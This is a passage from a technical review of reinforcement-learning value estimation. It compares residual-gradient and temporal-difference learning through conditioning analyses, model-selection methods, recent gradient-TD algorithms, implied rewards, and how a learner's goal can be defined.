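The residual gradient had found values that give a small Bellman error. If every ordinary state has the value −0.2, each ordinary step satisfies the Bellman equation, because −0.01 + 0.95 × (−0.2) = −0.2. The step into the goal earns 1, but the network had given the goal itself a value of −1.26, so this step also fits, because 1 + 0.95 × (−1.26) is about −0.2. The values of the other states therefore didn't reflect the reward, and nothing guided the agent towards the goal.

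This was possible because Yin and colleagues didn't fix the values of states where a run ends. Those values should be zero, since no reward can follow, but the data contained no transitions from those states. It did contain every action in every other state. If they had fixed the final values at zero, as is standard, only the optimal values would have had zero loss. The 38 failures are therefore mainly evidence of how the residual gradient behaves when the data has a gap, and they don't show that the loss has a bad minimum when there is no gap.

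Yin and colleagues also trained with only the half of the gradient that TD leaves out. The goal ended with the lowest value of any state and the traps with the highest. This half changes the target to match the prediction, so an unexpectedly high reward lowers the value of the next state, and a penalty raises it.

A good policy depends more on ranking actions correctly than on accurate values. In Cart-Pole, the agent earns 1 per step and loses 5 when the pole falls. The average final loss was 0.017 for the residual gradient and 0.138 for TD, but TD's policies were better. In nine of ten runs, the residual gradient gave the fallen states an average value above 7.69, which is what balancing forever is worth at γ = 0.87. TD valued them at less than −30. The correct value is zero, so TD's estimates were also badly wrong, but undervaluing those states led the agent to keep the pole upright.

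### Choosing between finished value functions

Someone who has trained several value functions with different settings has to pick one, often without being able to test the resulting policies. Jiang and Xie point out that this is hard even when the data cover everything relevant. For example, FQE can help to choose between policies, but it has its own settings, which must also be chosen.

One approach is to estimate the Bellman error properly. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) proposes training the candidates on 80% of the recorded runs and keeping the rest for validation. For each candidate, a separate regression predicts its average target, like the second function g in an earlier section, and the method selects the candidate whose values are closest to its own predicted targets. This deals with the double-sampling problem, but value errors can still cancel,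 and every candidate needs another model to tune.

More recent methods avoid squaring the Bellman error. One is LSTD-Tournament, from *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies each candidate's TD errors by the values of every candidate in turn, averages each product over the data, and uses the largest average in absolute size as the candidate's score. It then selects the candidate with the smallest score. A score of zero means that the Bellman error is orthogonal to all the candidates, which is the condition for a TD fixed point with the candidates as features. In effect, the method selects by TD's criterion instead of by the size of the Bellman error. It needs only one next state per transition.

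Liu and colleagues tested LSTD-Tournament on versions of the Hopper robot with different gravity or different amounts of random noise. Each test had 15 candidates and 3,200 transitions. Some other methods did better in particular versions but failed badly in others, while LSTD-Tournament was reliable in all of them. Most methods became less accurate as the researchers replaced data from the evaluated policy with data from a very different one.

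van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, start from a quantity that cancellation can't hide. Multiply the value error f at each state by f − γPf, the Bellman error with its sign reversed, and average over states. In the example at the start of this section, the constant error of 100 gives 100 × 1 = 100, and the alternating error of 1 gives 1 × 1.99 = 1.99, so the more accurate estimates now have the lower score. With on-policy weighting, this average is always at least 1 − γ times the mean squared value error. (Ollivier's loss, which TD learning descends under reversible policies, is exactly half of it.)

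Since f is unknown, van der Laan and colleagues substitute the difference between the candidate and each of its rivals, which equals f if that rival is exactly right. Because every candidate may be wrong, they subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the difference. They then judge each candidate by its worst score. For off-policy data, they either assume that a similar inequality holds or reweight the data to match the evaluated policy's visits.

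On Hopper, the version without reweighting often chose more accurately than LSTD-Tournament. On the full DeepOPE benchmark, a larger collection of simulated robot tasks, LSTD-Tournament had slightly lower errors overall. Reweighting helped in some settings, depending partly on how accurately the method could estimate the visits.

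## Why is gradient descent on the Bellman error slow, and have newer methods caught up?

Fujimoto and colleagues' networks stopped far from the true values even on a complete, deterministic run. The mean squared Bellman error is nearly flat in some directions around its minimum and steep in others, and gradient descent is slow on any loss with this shape. Several newer methods learn much faster, although some converge to a point other than the minimum of the Bellman error.

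### Flat and steep directions

*Toward Efficient Gradient-Based Value Estimation* (Sharifnassab and Sutton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two states that lead to each other, with γ = 0.8. Each state has its own value and equal weight, so L has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1). Value errors of size 1 in both states give Bellman errors of size 0.2 if the value errors have the same sign and 1.8 if they have opposite signs.

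TD learning changes the values in proportion to these errors. The residual gradient multiplies them by the transpose of L as well, which turns 0.2 into 0.04 and 1.8 into 3.24. (Both updates also contain a factor of one half from the weighting, which the step size can absorb.)

The steepest direction limits the step size α. With the residual gradient, any α above 2/3.24, or 0.62, makes the estimates overshoot further at every step, so each step can remove at most 2.5% of an error that the two states share. TD learning can use an α of up to 2/1.8, or 1.11, and remove up to 22% of that error per step.

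The condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest. It is 1.8/0.2 = 9 for TD learning here and 9² = 81 for the Bellman error. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the error by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). The table shows how many steps each method needs at that rate to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size.

| γ | κ, TD | κ, Bellman error | Steps, TD | Steps, residual gradient |
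|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 81 | 21 | 187 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 361 | 44 | 832 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 39,601 | 459 | about 91,000 |

In general, the curvature matrix of the loss, Φ′L′ΞLΦ, contains L twice, so the curvature for an error shared by all states is proportional to (1 − γ)². The two-state loop is reversible, so TD learning is also gradient descent there, but on a loss in which L appears only once.

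Long chains cause the same problem even without discounting. Suppose n states form a line, each leads to the next, and the only reward is 1 at the end. With γ = 1, every true value is 1. For 10 states, the condition number of the Bellman error is about 175, and the residual gradient needs about 400 steps to reduce the error to 1%. For 100 states, the condition number is about 16,400, and it needs about 38,000 steps. TD learning with a step size of 1 corrects one more state on each sweep, starting from the end, so every value is exactly right after n sweeps.

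Sharifnassab and Sutton prove that poor conditioning is typical when each state has its own value and equal weight. The condition number is then at least

((1 − γh)²/4) × min(1/(1 − γ)², l²)

where l is the average number of steps until a run ends and h is the average probability of staying in the same state. At γ = 0.99, if runs last at least 100 steps on average and h is at most 0.1, this is above 2,000. The flat direction in their proof is an error proportional to the expected number of steps remaining, which barely changes from one state to the next. The condition number can also be far larger than the bound. It exceeds 96 million when 100 states all lead to the same one, as in Baird's star problem but with a separate value for each state.

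No such bound holds for approximate values, because the choice of features can improve or worsen the conditioning. Choosing Φ = L⁻¹ would give a condition number of 1, and a redundant feature makes it infinite. In a test on a 200-state chain with random features, using fewer features improved the conditioning but made the values at the minimum less accurate.

The residual gradient is sometimes faster than TD. In *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Boehmer and Whiteson (2020) found it faster in a four-room maze with linear features, though they note that Schoknecht and Merke proved TD faster in a tabular setting.

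### How asymmetry can speed up TD learning

Schnell, Guastoni and Thuerey (2025), in *Temporal Difference Learning*, attribute TD's speed to the skew-symmetric part of its update matrix, which also stops it from being gradient descent. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part, whose entries change sign when the matrix is transposed. The skew-symmetric part is zero for gradient descent, but in TD it is usually nonzero and rotates the error while the symmetric part shrinks it. This rotation can move an error from a flat direction into a steep one, where it shrinks faster.

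The eigenvalues of the update matrix determine how fast errors shrink in the long run, and the skew part of TD's matrix changes them. In the two-state chain from earlier sections, with a separate value for each state and γ = 0.9, TD's matrix has rows (1, −0.9) and (0, 1). Its symmetric part alone has eigenvalues 0.55 and 1.45, but both eigenvalues of the full matrix are 1. In the 100-state line, adding the skew part raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.0005 to 1.

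Schnell and colleagues prove that adding a skew part to a positive definite symmetric part cannot reduce the smallest real part of the eigenvalues. A small skew part generally raises this value, and the rise can be very steep when the symmetric part is badly conditioned. A very large skew part makes the estimates circle the solution, which limits the step size.

This explains only part of TD's advantage. It compares TD's matrix with the symmetric part of that matrix, whereas the residual gradient uses a different matrix. In the two-state loop, TD's matrix has no skew part, yet TD needs only 459 steps at γ = 0.99 because its matrix contains L once, while the residual gradient's contains it twice. The analysis also covers only the long-run rate. In the 100-state line, the estimate furthest from the reward doesn't change until the hundredth sweep.

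Schnell and colleagues also assume that TD converges and infer that the symmetric part of its matrix must be positive definite, which doesn't follow. In Baird's star problem with a separate value for each of the six states and γ = 0.99, TD converges because the eigenvalues of its matrix are 1 and 0.01. But the symmetric part has an eigenvalue of −0.71, so the theorem doesn't apply.

They also propose a hybrid that calculates both updates and, for each weight, takes the sign from the residual gradient and the size from TD. They prove that it converges when there are two weights and both methods have the same solution. If the solutions differ, the result can depend on the starting point. For example, when the two states of the chain share one value w and the learner uses average updates, starting at w = 0 makes it climb to 0.909 and stop, because TD's update is zero there. If it starts at w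 = 2, it descends to 0.990 and then jitters around it, because the residual gradient changes sign there but TD's update is not zero.

On the seven-state version of the star problem, the hybrid reduced the loss to about 10⁻¹⁰, while the residual gradient stalled near 10⁻⁶ and TD diverged. On a 10 by 10 grid with 100 weights, TD diverged again, but the hybrid was no faster than the residual gradient.

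### Rescaling the gradient

The Gauss-Newton method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which lengthens the steps in flat directions. With linear features and exact averages, one full step reaches the minimum. But a network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Sharifnassab and Sutton's RAN (residual approximate Gauss-Newton) algorithm approximates the method with one extra vector, m, which has one entry per weight.

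Let y = x(s) − γx(s′), and let δ₂ be the TD error from a second, independent next state. After each transition, RAN makes three changes:

1. m ← λm + βδ₂y
2. m ← m − β(m·y)y
3. w ← w + αm

Here β is another step size and λ is slightly below 1. The first line accumulates residual-gradient steps, and the second removes some of m in the direction of y. This removal happens often in directions where y is usually large, which keeps m small there, but m can build up in flat directions. For a neural network, y is the gradient of v̂(s) − γv̂(s′).

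Rescaling the gradient doesn't move the point where it is zero, so RAN keeps the Bellman-error solution, which is 0.990 in the chain with one shared value. A version of RAN for random environments replaces δ₂ with a learned prediction, as GTD2 does. Like GTD2, it can end at either the Bellman-error solution or the temporal-difference fixed point, depending on what the function that makes the prediction can represent.

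On a version of Baird's hall problem with 50 states, a 1% chance of ending at each step and γ = 0.99, RAN was about 30 times as fast as the residual gradient and close to TD(0) in speed. On the star problem, RAN was about 200 times as fast as the residual gradient, and the version of RAN with a learned prediction was about 200 times as fast as GTD2.

Neural networks add another difficulty. Successive states usually have similar features, so y is small on most transitions, but it is large when a run ends because there are no next state's features to subtract. In the chain with one shared value, y is 0.1 on leaving state 1 and 1 on leaving state 2. With β = 3, the second line of RAN multiplies m by 0.97 after the first transition and by −2 after the last, which reverses m's direction.

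A smaller β would slow all learning. Capping large gradients, the usual remedy, would discard information from the transitions that tie the estimates to the end of a run. Sharifnassab and Sutton instead split a large update into several equal parts. With their default threshold of 1.2, an update ten times the average size becomes nine parts. The learner applies one part immediately and stores the other eight to apply at random later times. On average, fewer than one part per step enters the store, and the learner can use up to one per step, so the store doesn't grow indefinitely.

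The complete algorithm, RANS, combines RAN with this splitting and with step sizes that adapt to each weight. RANS was tested against TD and the residual gradient as the value-learning part of agents that also choose actions. The tasks were Acrobot and Cart-Pole, with a network of 64 hidden units, and the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, with larger networks. RANS earned more reward than both alternatives on all four tasks, and each step took at most twice as much computation as a residual-gradient step. None of the agents reused past data, as most competitive methods do, so the results don't show how RANS compares with the best agents on these tasks.

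### Adding a little of the missing gradient

Zhang and colleagues applied Baird's mixture of the two updates to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions such as motor forces. DDPG trains one network to estimate action values Q(s,a) and another to choose actions. It calculates its targets with a slowly changing copy of the weights to stabilise learning.

Simply adding the missing gradient term to DDPG didn't help. In the mixture, values also adjust to the states before them, and nothing steadied those changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the slow copy, written Q̄, in both directions. For a transition from s to s′, where a′ is the action chosen in s′, each update has two parts:

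- It moves Q(s,a) towards reward + γQ̄(s′,a′), as DDPG does.
- It moves Q(s′,a′) so that reward + γQ(s′,a′) comes closer to Q̄(s,a), with this change multiplied by the mixing weight φ.

They tried seven values of φ on one task, in which a simulated walker has to stand up, and used the best, 0.05, everywhere. All the versions they tried failed with φ at 0.8 or 1. Over 33 control tasks with five runs each, their method's area under the learning curve, which increases with faster learning and better final performance, was 20% higher than DDPG's on the median task and 41% higher on average. On three Atari video games, a similar modification of DQN performed about the same as the original.

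The solution stays close to TD's. Once the slow copy has caught up, the average update is Baird's mixture, which gives w = 0.913 in the chain at φ = 0.05, compared with 0.909 for TD. These results support using a small amount of the residual gradient, but they provide little evidence about the Bellman-error solution.

### Gradient-TD methods in large networks

Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, descend a projected Bellman error instead. One-step methods pass information about a reward back only one state at a time, so they replaced the TD error with a weighted sum over the following steps:

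δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. A second network h learns to predict this sum, and a penalty keeps its weights small. The update for the values is the corresponding TD update plus a correction that uses h, as in TDC. With linear features shared by both functions, the target is the fixed point of TD(λ), which is the ordinary TD fixed point at λ = 0. For neural networks, Elelimy and colleagues note that nobody has proved that updates of the TDC type converge.

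They used this method to train the value network in PPO. In 30 runs on each of four simulated robots, the new version clearly outperformed standard PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah and performed similarly on Walker and Hopper. But they tuned the new version's settings on these tasks and left PPO at commonly used defaults, which favours the new method. They also tested a version that learns from each transition once, without storing it. It beat StreamQ, a recent semi-gradient method for the same setting, on all five games in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games.

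### Training a sequence of value functions

Full-sized Atari games are a harder test. Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, say that no gradient-TD method had previously been competitive there. Their method trains several value functions at once, each representing one more application of the Bellman operator than the last. With five trained functions, it works as follows:

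1. Hold Q₀ fixed and train Q₁ to Q₅ together.
2. Move each function towards the target calculated from the previous one, as TD learning does.
3. Also change each of Q₁ to Q₄ so that its own target becomes easier for the next function to match. Learned predictions of the errors supply this part of the gradient without a second sample.
4. At regular intervals, replace each function with the next in the sequence and continue.

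The loss is the sum of the squared differences between each function and the Bellman operator applied to the previous one. An earlier method, iterated TD, is meant to minimise the same sum but omits the third step, so the sum can grow during training. The new method converged on the star problem, where iterated TD diverged. On the hall problem, it was faster than the residual gradient but slower than TD.

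The solution depends on the number of functions. In the chain with one shared value, suppose the weights settle completely between replacements and the error predictions are exact. One function gives 0.909, because the method is then ordinary TD with a frozen target. Two functions give 0.963, five give 0.989, and larger numbers approach 0.990, the minimum of the Bellman error. If the error predictions can use only the same constant feature as the values, any number of functions gives 0.909. The Atari agents calculate values and error predictions as weighted sums of the same learned features, which suggests that the solution they are trained towards is closer to the TD solution.

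Vincent and colleagues combined their method with three standard semi-gradient agents: DQN, SAC (soft actor-critic, for continuous actions) and CQL (conservative Q-learning, for fixed datasets). The table gives the area under the learning curve as a percentage of the standard agent's. The last column gives results for an existing gradient-TD method that trains only one value function.

| Test | Standard agent | Sequence of value functions | One value function |
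|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Atari games | DQN | 120% | 70% |
| Same games, stronger network and training | Improved DQN | 105% | below 100% |
| Same, with 16 times as many updates per step of experience | Improved DQN | about 130% | above 100% |
| 6 simulated robots | SAC | 107% | below 100% |
| 10 Atari games, fixed data | CQL | about 200% | above 100% |

(For the third row, the paper's text describes performance as 130% higher than DQN's, but its plot shows about 130% of DQN's level.) The new method also beat iterated DQN on the Atari games, so training a sequence doesn't explain the whole improvement. Its advantage was largest when the agents learned from fixed data or reused their experience heavily. When they made only one update per 32 steps, all the methods performed about equally. Each of the new method's updates takes more computation than DQN's, so the comparison overstates its advantage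 for settings where experience is easy to collect and computing time is scarce.

### Do semi-gradient methods still lead?

Gradient methods have caught up with comparable semi-gradient agents and moved ahead where data are limited, but they have not yet beaten the best semi-gradient agents on standard benchmarks. Vincent and colleagues write that all state-of-the-art TD methods use semi-gradient updates. Their gradient agents beat semi-gradient agents of the same type, but DQN dates from 2015 and SAC from 2018, and even the improved DQN is not among the strongest Atari agents. The advantage also fell from 20% to 5% against an improved baseline.

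Plain residual minimisation hasn't caught up. Lee and Yang's deep version performed worse than DQN on three of five small control tasks, and Zhang and colleagues' agents failed when they used the complete residual gradient. RANS is the clearest example of a fast method that keeps the Bellman-error solution, but its tests with neural networks cover only four tasks.

Language models may be an exception. The ordinary loss is very flat on a long chain because the final reward has to pass back through thousands of states one at a time. The loss that Yuan and colleagues use covers a whole response at once, so the final reward affects every token in a single update.

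## For which decision problem is each learned value function exactly right?

When the features can't represent the true values, each method learns values that are wrong for the actual problem but exactly right for some other problem with different rewards or transitions. Comparing that problem with the actual one is another way to describe what the method has learned.

### The implied reward

Suppose we keep the true transitions and ask which rewards would make v̂ correct. These rewards, r̂, would have to satisfy the Bellman equation v̂ = r̂ + γPv̂, so

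r̂ = v̂ − γPv̂ = Lv̂

This is the implied reward of v̂. Because L is invertible, each value function has exactly one implied reward, and no two value functions share one.

In the two-state chain with one shared value w, the implied rewards are 0.1w in state 1 and w in state 2. At the TD fixed point they are 0.091 and 0.909. With those rewards, the true value of state 2 would be 0.909, and so would the true value of state 1, since 0.091 + 0.9 × 0.909 = 0.909.

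Substituting r̂ into the Bellman error gives

Tv̂ − v̂ = r + γPv̂ − v̂ = r − r̂

The Bellman error at a state is therefore the true reward minus the implied reward, so residual minimisation picks the representable value function whose implied reward is closest to the true one. Scherrer writes this distance, the square root of the loss, as ‖LΦw − r‖ξ, but does not interpret LΦw as a reward. In the chain, residual minimisation gives implied rewards of 0.099 and 0.990, which are closer overall to the true rewards of 0 and 1 than TD's are.

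The closest rewards don't necessarily give the closest values. The value error is L⁻¹ times the Bellman error, as *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) also proves. The value error is therefore the value function of a problem whose reward is the gap r − r̂, so small gaps can add up over a run.

### The projected problem

The TD fixed point satisfies v̂ = ΠTv̂, which we can expand as

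v̂ = Πr + γΠPv̂

The TD equation looks like a Bellman equation with rewards Πr and transitions ΠP. For on-policy weighting, Schoknecht proved that its only solution is (I − γΠP)⁻¹Πr and described TD as solving a "projected" problem exactly. To get the closest fit to the true value function, one instead solves the actual problem and then projects the answer. The formula for the TD solution also holds for any other weighting under which the TD equation has a unique solution.

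Parr, Li and colleagues (2008) reached the same result in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* by considering a learner that builds a model of its environment. The learner uses least squares to predict the next state's features and the reward from the current features, then calculates the exact values for this model. Parr and colleagues proved that these values are the TD fixed point, so TD learning gives the same answer without building a model.

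The example with features 1 and 2 shows what such a model can look like. Both states lead to state 2, so the next feature is always 2. With equal weights, the best prediction that is a multiple of the current feature is 1.2 times that feature, and the best prediction of the reward is 0.4 times it. In the model, the feature therefore grows by 20% at every step. With γ = 0.8, each unit of the feature is worth

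0.4(1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + …) = 0.4/0.04 = 10

TD learns w = 10. Its value estimates are far too high because they are correct for a feature that keeps growing, whereas the real feature never exceeds 2.

The model also explains TD's strange answers at higher discounts. At γ = 5/6, discounting cancels the growth, so the sum is infinite and the TD equation has no solution. At γ = 0.9, each term is 1.08 times the one before, so the sum is again infinite, but the formula 0.4/(1 − 1.08) still gives −5. This value solves the projected equation but is not the discounted sum of any rewards, even in the model.

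Parr and colleagues also showed that the Bellman error at the TD fixed point is the sum of two parts. One is the model's error in predicting rewards, r − Πr. The other is its error in predicting the next features, multiplied by γ and the weights. In the example at γ = 0.8, the Bellman errors are 6 and −3. The reward errors contribute −0.4 and 0.2, and the feature errors contribute 6.4 and −3.2, so nearly all of the Bellman error comes from predicting the next features.

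### The A-presplit example again

In the A-presplit example, A1 leads to B and A2 leads to C, but the two A states share one value. With γ = 1, the implied reward in A1 is the value of A minus the value of B, and the implied reward in B is the value of B, because the run ends there. The same applies to A2 and C, with C in place of B.

| | A1 | A2 | B | C | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
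| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Implied reward, residual minimisation | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Implied reward, TD fixed point | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

By contrast, TD's projected problem keeps the true rewards, because the features can represent them (Πr = r), and changes only the transitions. The projection averages what follows A1 with what follows A2, so each leads to B or C with equal probability. This is the A-split example, in which TD's values of 1/2, 1 and 0 are exactly right.

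### Wrong wants or wrong beliefs?

Decision theory commonly explains choices by combining beliefs about what will happen with wants, meaning how good each outcome would be. If transitions stand for beliefs and rewards for wants, then in the example residual minimisation seems to correspond to correct beliefs and slightly wrong wants, and TD to correct wants and the mistaken belief that chance decides what follows A. This reading is an inference from the formulas, and neither Scherrer nor Schoknecht proposes it.

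In this example, it is at least reasonable to assume the decision problem for which TD's value function is exactly right, because a learner that observes only the features can't distinguish A-presplit from A-split.

For many other features, however, ΠP can't describe beliefs, because its entries aren't probabilities. The entries are always probabilities if the features sort the states into groups with one shared value each, since the projection then only averages within each group. Suppose instead that three states form a loop, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, and that the estimates must lie on a straight line, with the states at positions −1, 0 and 1. If the projection weights the states equally, as on-policy weighting does here, then ΠP gives state 1 a weight of 5/6 on moving to state 2, 1/3 on moving to state 3 and −1/6 on staying in state 1. These weights add up to 1, but they aren't transition probabilities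 because one is negative.

The contrast also depends on describing the two methods differently. TD's values have an implied reward too, as the table shows, so we could equally describe TD as using the correct transition probabilities and the wrong rewards. Scherrer showed that residual minimisation solves an obliquely projected equation, so its values also have a projected problem. In A-presplit, this problem keeps the true rewards, but B leads to C with probability 1/2 and to itself with probability −1/2. The values satisfy the equation at B, since 1 + ½ × ¼ − ½ × ¾ = ¾. With the true rewards, no genuine probabilities could give B a value of ¾, because B earns 1 and none of the learned values is negative, which would make B worth at least 1.

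That seems to favour the original contrast, but the example with features 1 and 2 reverses it. At γ = 0.8, residual minimisation values the states at 0.77 and 1.54. These values are exactly right for the true rewards of 0 and 1 if the process can end early:

- State 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.625, and otherwise the run ends.
- State 2 leads to itself with probability 0.4375, and otherwise the run ends.

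TD values the states at 10 and 20. For state 2 to earn a reward of 1 and be worth 20, the next state would have to be worth 23.75 on average, which is more than either state is worth. So in this example, only the residual-minimising learner can be described as having the right rewards but the wrong transition probabilities. Which description fits a learner depends on the problem as well as the method.

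For any transition matrix P′, v̂ is exactly right if the rewards are v̂ − γP′v̂. So a value function rules out most combinations of beliefs and wants, but it doesn't determine either one separately. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) interprets deliberately cautious value estimates as exact for an "induced MDP", which differs from the real decision process only in its rewards. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) shows that, for another form of caution, the cautious update is an ordinary Bellman update with different transition probabilities.

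### When the learned values are correct

Explaining a perfect value function should not require an incorrect model of the environment or an incorrect reward. The implied reward meets this requirement because it equals the true reward if and only if v̂ = v.

The projected problem can fail it. Parr and colleagues point out that if the only feature is the true value function, the model usually has errors in both rewards and transitions, which cancel. In the two-state chain, this feature is 0.9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and TD finds the correct weight of 1. But the projected problem is

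| | Reward | Probability that state 2 comes next |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, actual | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, projected | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| State 2, actual | 1 | 0 |
| State 2, projected | 0.55 | 0.50 |

These are valid probabilities, and the run ends with the remaining probability. Read as the learner's beliefs about the transitions, they would put the chance of reaching state 2 below one half, although the learner always reaches it. The implied reward is therefore the safer description when we know the true transitions. The projected problem still helps explain TD's values, as with the growing feature.

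The two descriptions agree if the expected next value of every feature is a weighted sum of the current features. Parr and colleagues proved that the TD fixed point is then the exact value function for the true transitions with rewards Πr, so its implied reward is Πr.

Residual minimisation and the temporal-difference fixed point give the same values if each column of PΦ is a linear combination of the columns of Φ. The columns of LΦ are then also combinations of the columns of Φ. Since L is invertible, the two sets of columns span the same functions, so the two methods' orthogonality conditions are equivalent. This happens in Dann and colleagues' example because its only feature is a constant and the process never ends. Both methods give every state a value of 1, which is exactly right for the true transitions if each state earns 0.2, the average of the true rewards of −0.8 and 1.2.

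### Implied rewards for actions

If the agent chooses actions, a function Q(s,a) implies a reward for every action in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, uses this fact. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) defines an inverse Bellman operator that subtracts the discounted expected value of the next state from Q(s,a). That next-state value includes a bonus for randomness in the policy. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function.

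The method trains a single action-value network on an expert's demonstrations and then calculates rewards from it. Although the learner has no access to the real rewards, the calculated ones correlated strongly and positively with them on standard benchmarks.

The correspondence between action values and rewards is one-to-one only if the policy, transitions and discount are all fixed, as *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) specifies. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that an action with a value of 0.9 leads to a state where the two available actions have values of 1 and 0. If the policy always takes the better action in that state, the implied reward of the original action is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If the policy chooses by coin toss, the implied reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), which fits action values to preferences between pieces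 of behaviour, therefore uses the updated policy in its inverse operator whenever the policy changes.

For an agent that seeks the best policy, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) defines the implied reward with a maximum over next actions:

R_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

Q is then exactly the optimal value function for the implied reward R_Q. The Bellman error is still the true reward minus R_Q, so minimising the residual again means choosing the Q whose implied reward is closest to the true reward.

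In Lee and Yang's example, where two actions both earn −1 but must have values of w and −w, the loss has two minima. At the minimum near w = 0.497, the implied rewards are about 0.05 and −0.94, so the first action is better in the implied problem, although the two are equally good in the actual one. The other minimum swaps the two implied rewards, which are just as close to the actual rewards.

Calculating an implied reward requires the learned values as well as the transitions, and behaviour alone reveals much less about it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the optimal policy and its value function together determine the reward, but the policy gives no direct information about the value function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a reward of zero everywhere is always consistent with an agent's behaviour, since every policy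 is then optimal. In A-presplit, an agent choosing between B and C would choose B with either method's values, so its choice couldn't reveal whether the implied reward in B was 3/4 or 1.

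## Should a learner's goal be read from a loss or from the point where learning settles?

A value learner's goal can be defined by the loss its updates descend or by what the points where it settles have in common. On the loss-based view, the residual gradient's goal is a small mean squared Bellman error. TD learning usually has no goal on this view, because the Jacobian of its average update isn't symmetric, so the update isn't the gradient of any loss. On the fixed-point view, TD learning's goal is values with zero projected Bellman error. The residual gradient also has a goal on this view, since it settles where the gradient of its loss is zero.

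A learner's goal can't be reliably read from either a loss or the point where learning settles, because many losses can fit the same learner and different learners can settle at the same point. We can learn more about the goal by disturbing the learner and watching how it responds.

### Finding a loss afterwards

Once we know where TD learning settles, we can write down a loss that is smallest there, such as the squared projected Bellman error or the squared length of the average update. Asadi, Sabach and colleagues (2023) note in *TD Convergence* that the designers of gradient-TD methods chose their losses so that the minimum would be TD's fixed point.

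TD updates can raise these losses. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, every reward is zero and γ = 0.9. Each state has its own estimate and equal weight, so both losses are proportional to the mean squared Bellman error. The estimates start at 9.5 and 10, so the Bellman errors are −0.5 and −1, and their mean square is 0.625. One TD(0) sweep over both states with α = 0.1 moves the estimates to 9.45 and 9.9, closer to the true values of zero. But the Bellman errors become −0.54 and −0.99, and their mean square rises to 0.636. It keeps rising until the ninth sweep, when it reaches 0.676, and then falls towards zero.

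We could weaken the loss-based view to require only that the updates lower some loss, even if they don't follow its gradient. Nota and Thomas (2019) draw this distinction for policy updates in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, where an update can improve an objective without being its gradient. The example meets the weaker requirement because v̂(1)² + 3v̂(2)² falls on every sweep.

This version is too easy to satisfy. The same holds if we replace the 3 with any larger number, so the sweeps don't determine a unique loss. Lyapunov's theorem on stable linear systems also guarantees that such a loss exists for every linear TD learner whose average updates converge from any starting point, so finding one shows only that the learner converges.

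### Fixed points that repel the learner

We can't identify the learner from its end point alone either. If the features can represent the true values, TD learning and residual minimisation normally both converge to those values. If they can't, the residual solution usually satisfies its own projected fixed-point equation, as Scherrer showed, so such equations aren't unique to TD.

A learner can also have a fixed point that it never reaches. In the example with features 1 and 2, TD(0) moves away from its fixed point of −5 at γ = 0.9, so it would be odd to call that point its goal.

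The fixed-point view therefore has to require stability, meaning that the learner returns to the point from a range of nearby starting points. Stability depends on more than the equation's solution. Asadi and colleagues study Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's version of this problem, which has zero rewards and a probability ε that the run ends at state 2. The fixed point is w = 0 for every weighting of the two states. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, complete refitting converges to it only if state 1 has less than about 21% of the weight. With more weight on state 1, the learner moves further and further from the correct answer.

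### Disturbing the learner

In the earlier two-state chain with separate values and γ = 0.9, both methods settle at the true values. If one estimate is then raised by 1, the learner recovers through small average updates. The table shows how far the other estimate moves before it returns.

| Disturbance | Largest change in the other estimate, TD | Largest change in the other estimate, residual gradient |
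|---|---|---|
| Raise v̂(1) by 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Raise v̂(2) by 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

After a disturbance to state 1, TD learning corrects state 1 and leaves state 2 alone. The residual gradient also temporarily raises the estimate for state 2, because this reduces the Bellman residual at state 1. Under the residual gradient, each state responds equally to a disturbance in the other because the derivative matrix is symmetric, so this experiment can test for symmetry from the learner's behaviour alone. The essay *Partial Agency* calls one-way optimisation like TD learning's "directionality".

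When states share weights, TD learning can also change the estimates of later states, as it does in Baird's star problem. Replacing the next state with one that has the same estimated value but different features still distinguishes the two methods. The TD(0) update, α δ x(s), stays the same because it doesn't contain the next state's features, while the residual-gradient update does contain them and so changes. TD learning can therefore change a later prediction, but its update doesn't depend on whether that change would make the later prediction more consistent with the earlier one.

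With approximate values, the difference can become permanent. In the A-presplit example, residual minimisation leaves B at 3/4 instead of 1 because this reduces the error in the preceding state.

### A sequence of losses

Asadi and colleagues propose a view in between, on which TD learning descends a different loss at every step. They write the loss with two sets of weights. A frozen copy θ supplies the targets, and w supplies the predictions:

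H(θ, w) = ½‖r + γPΦθ − Φw‖ξ²

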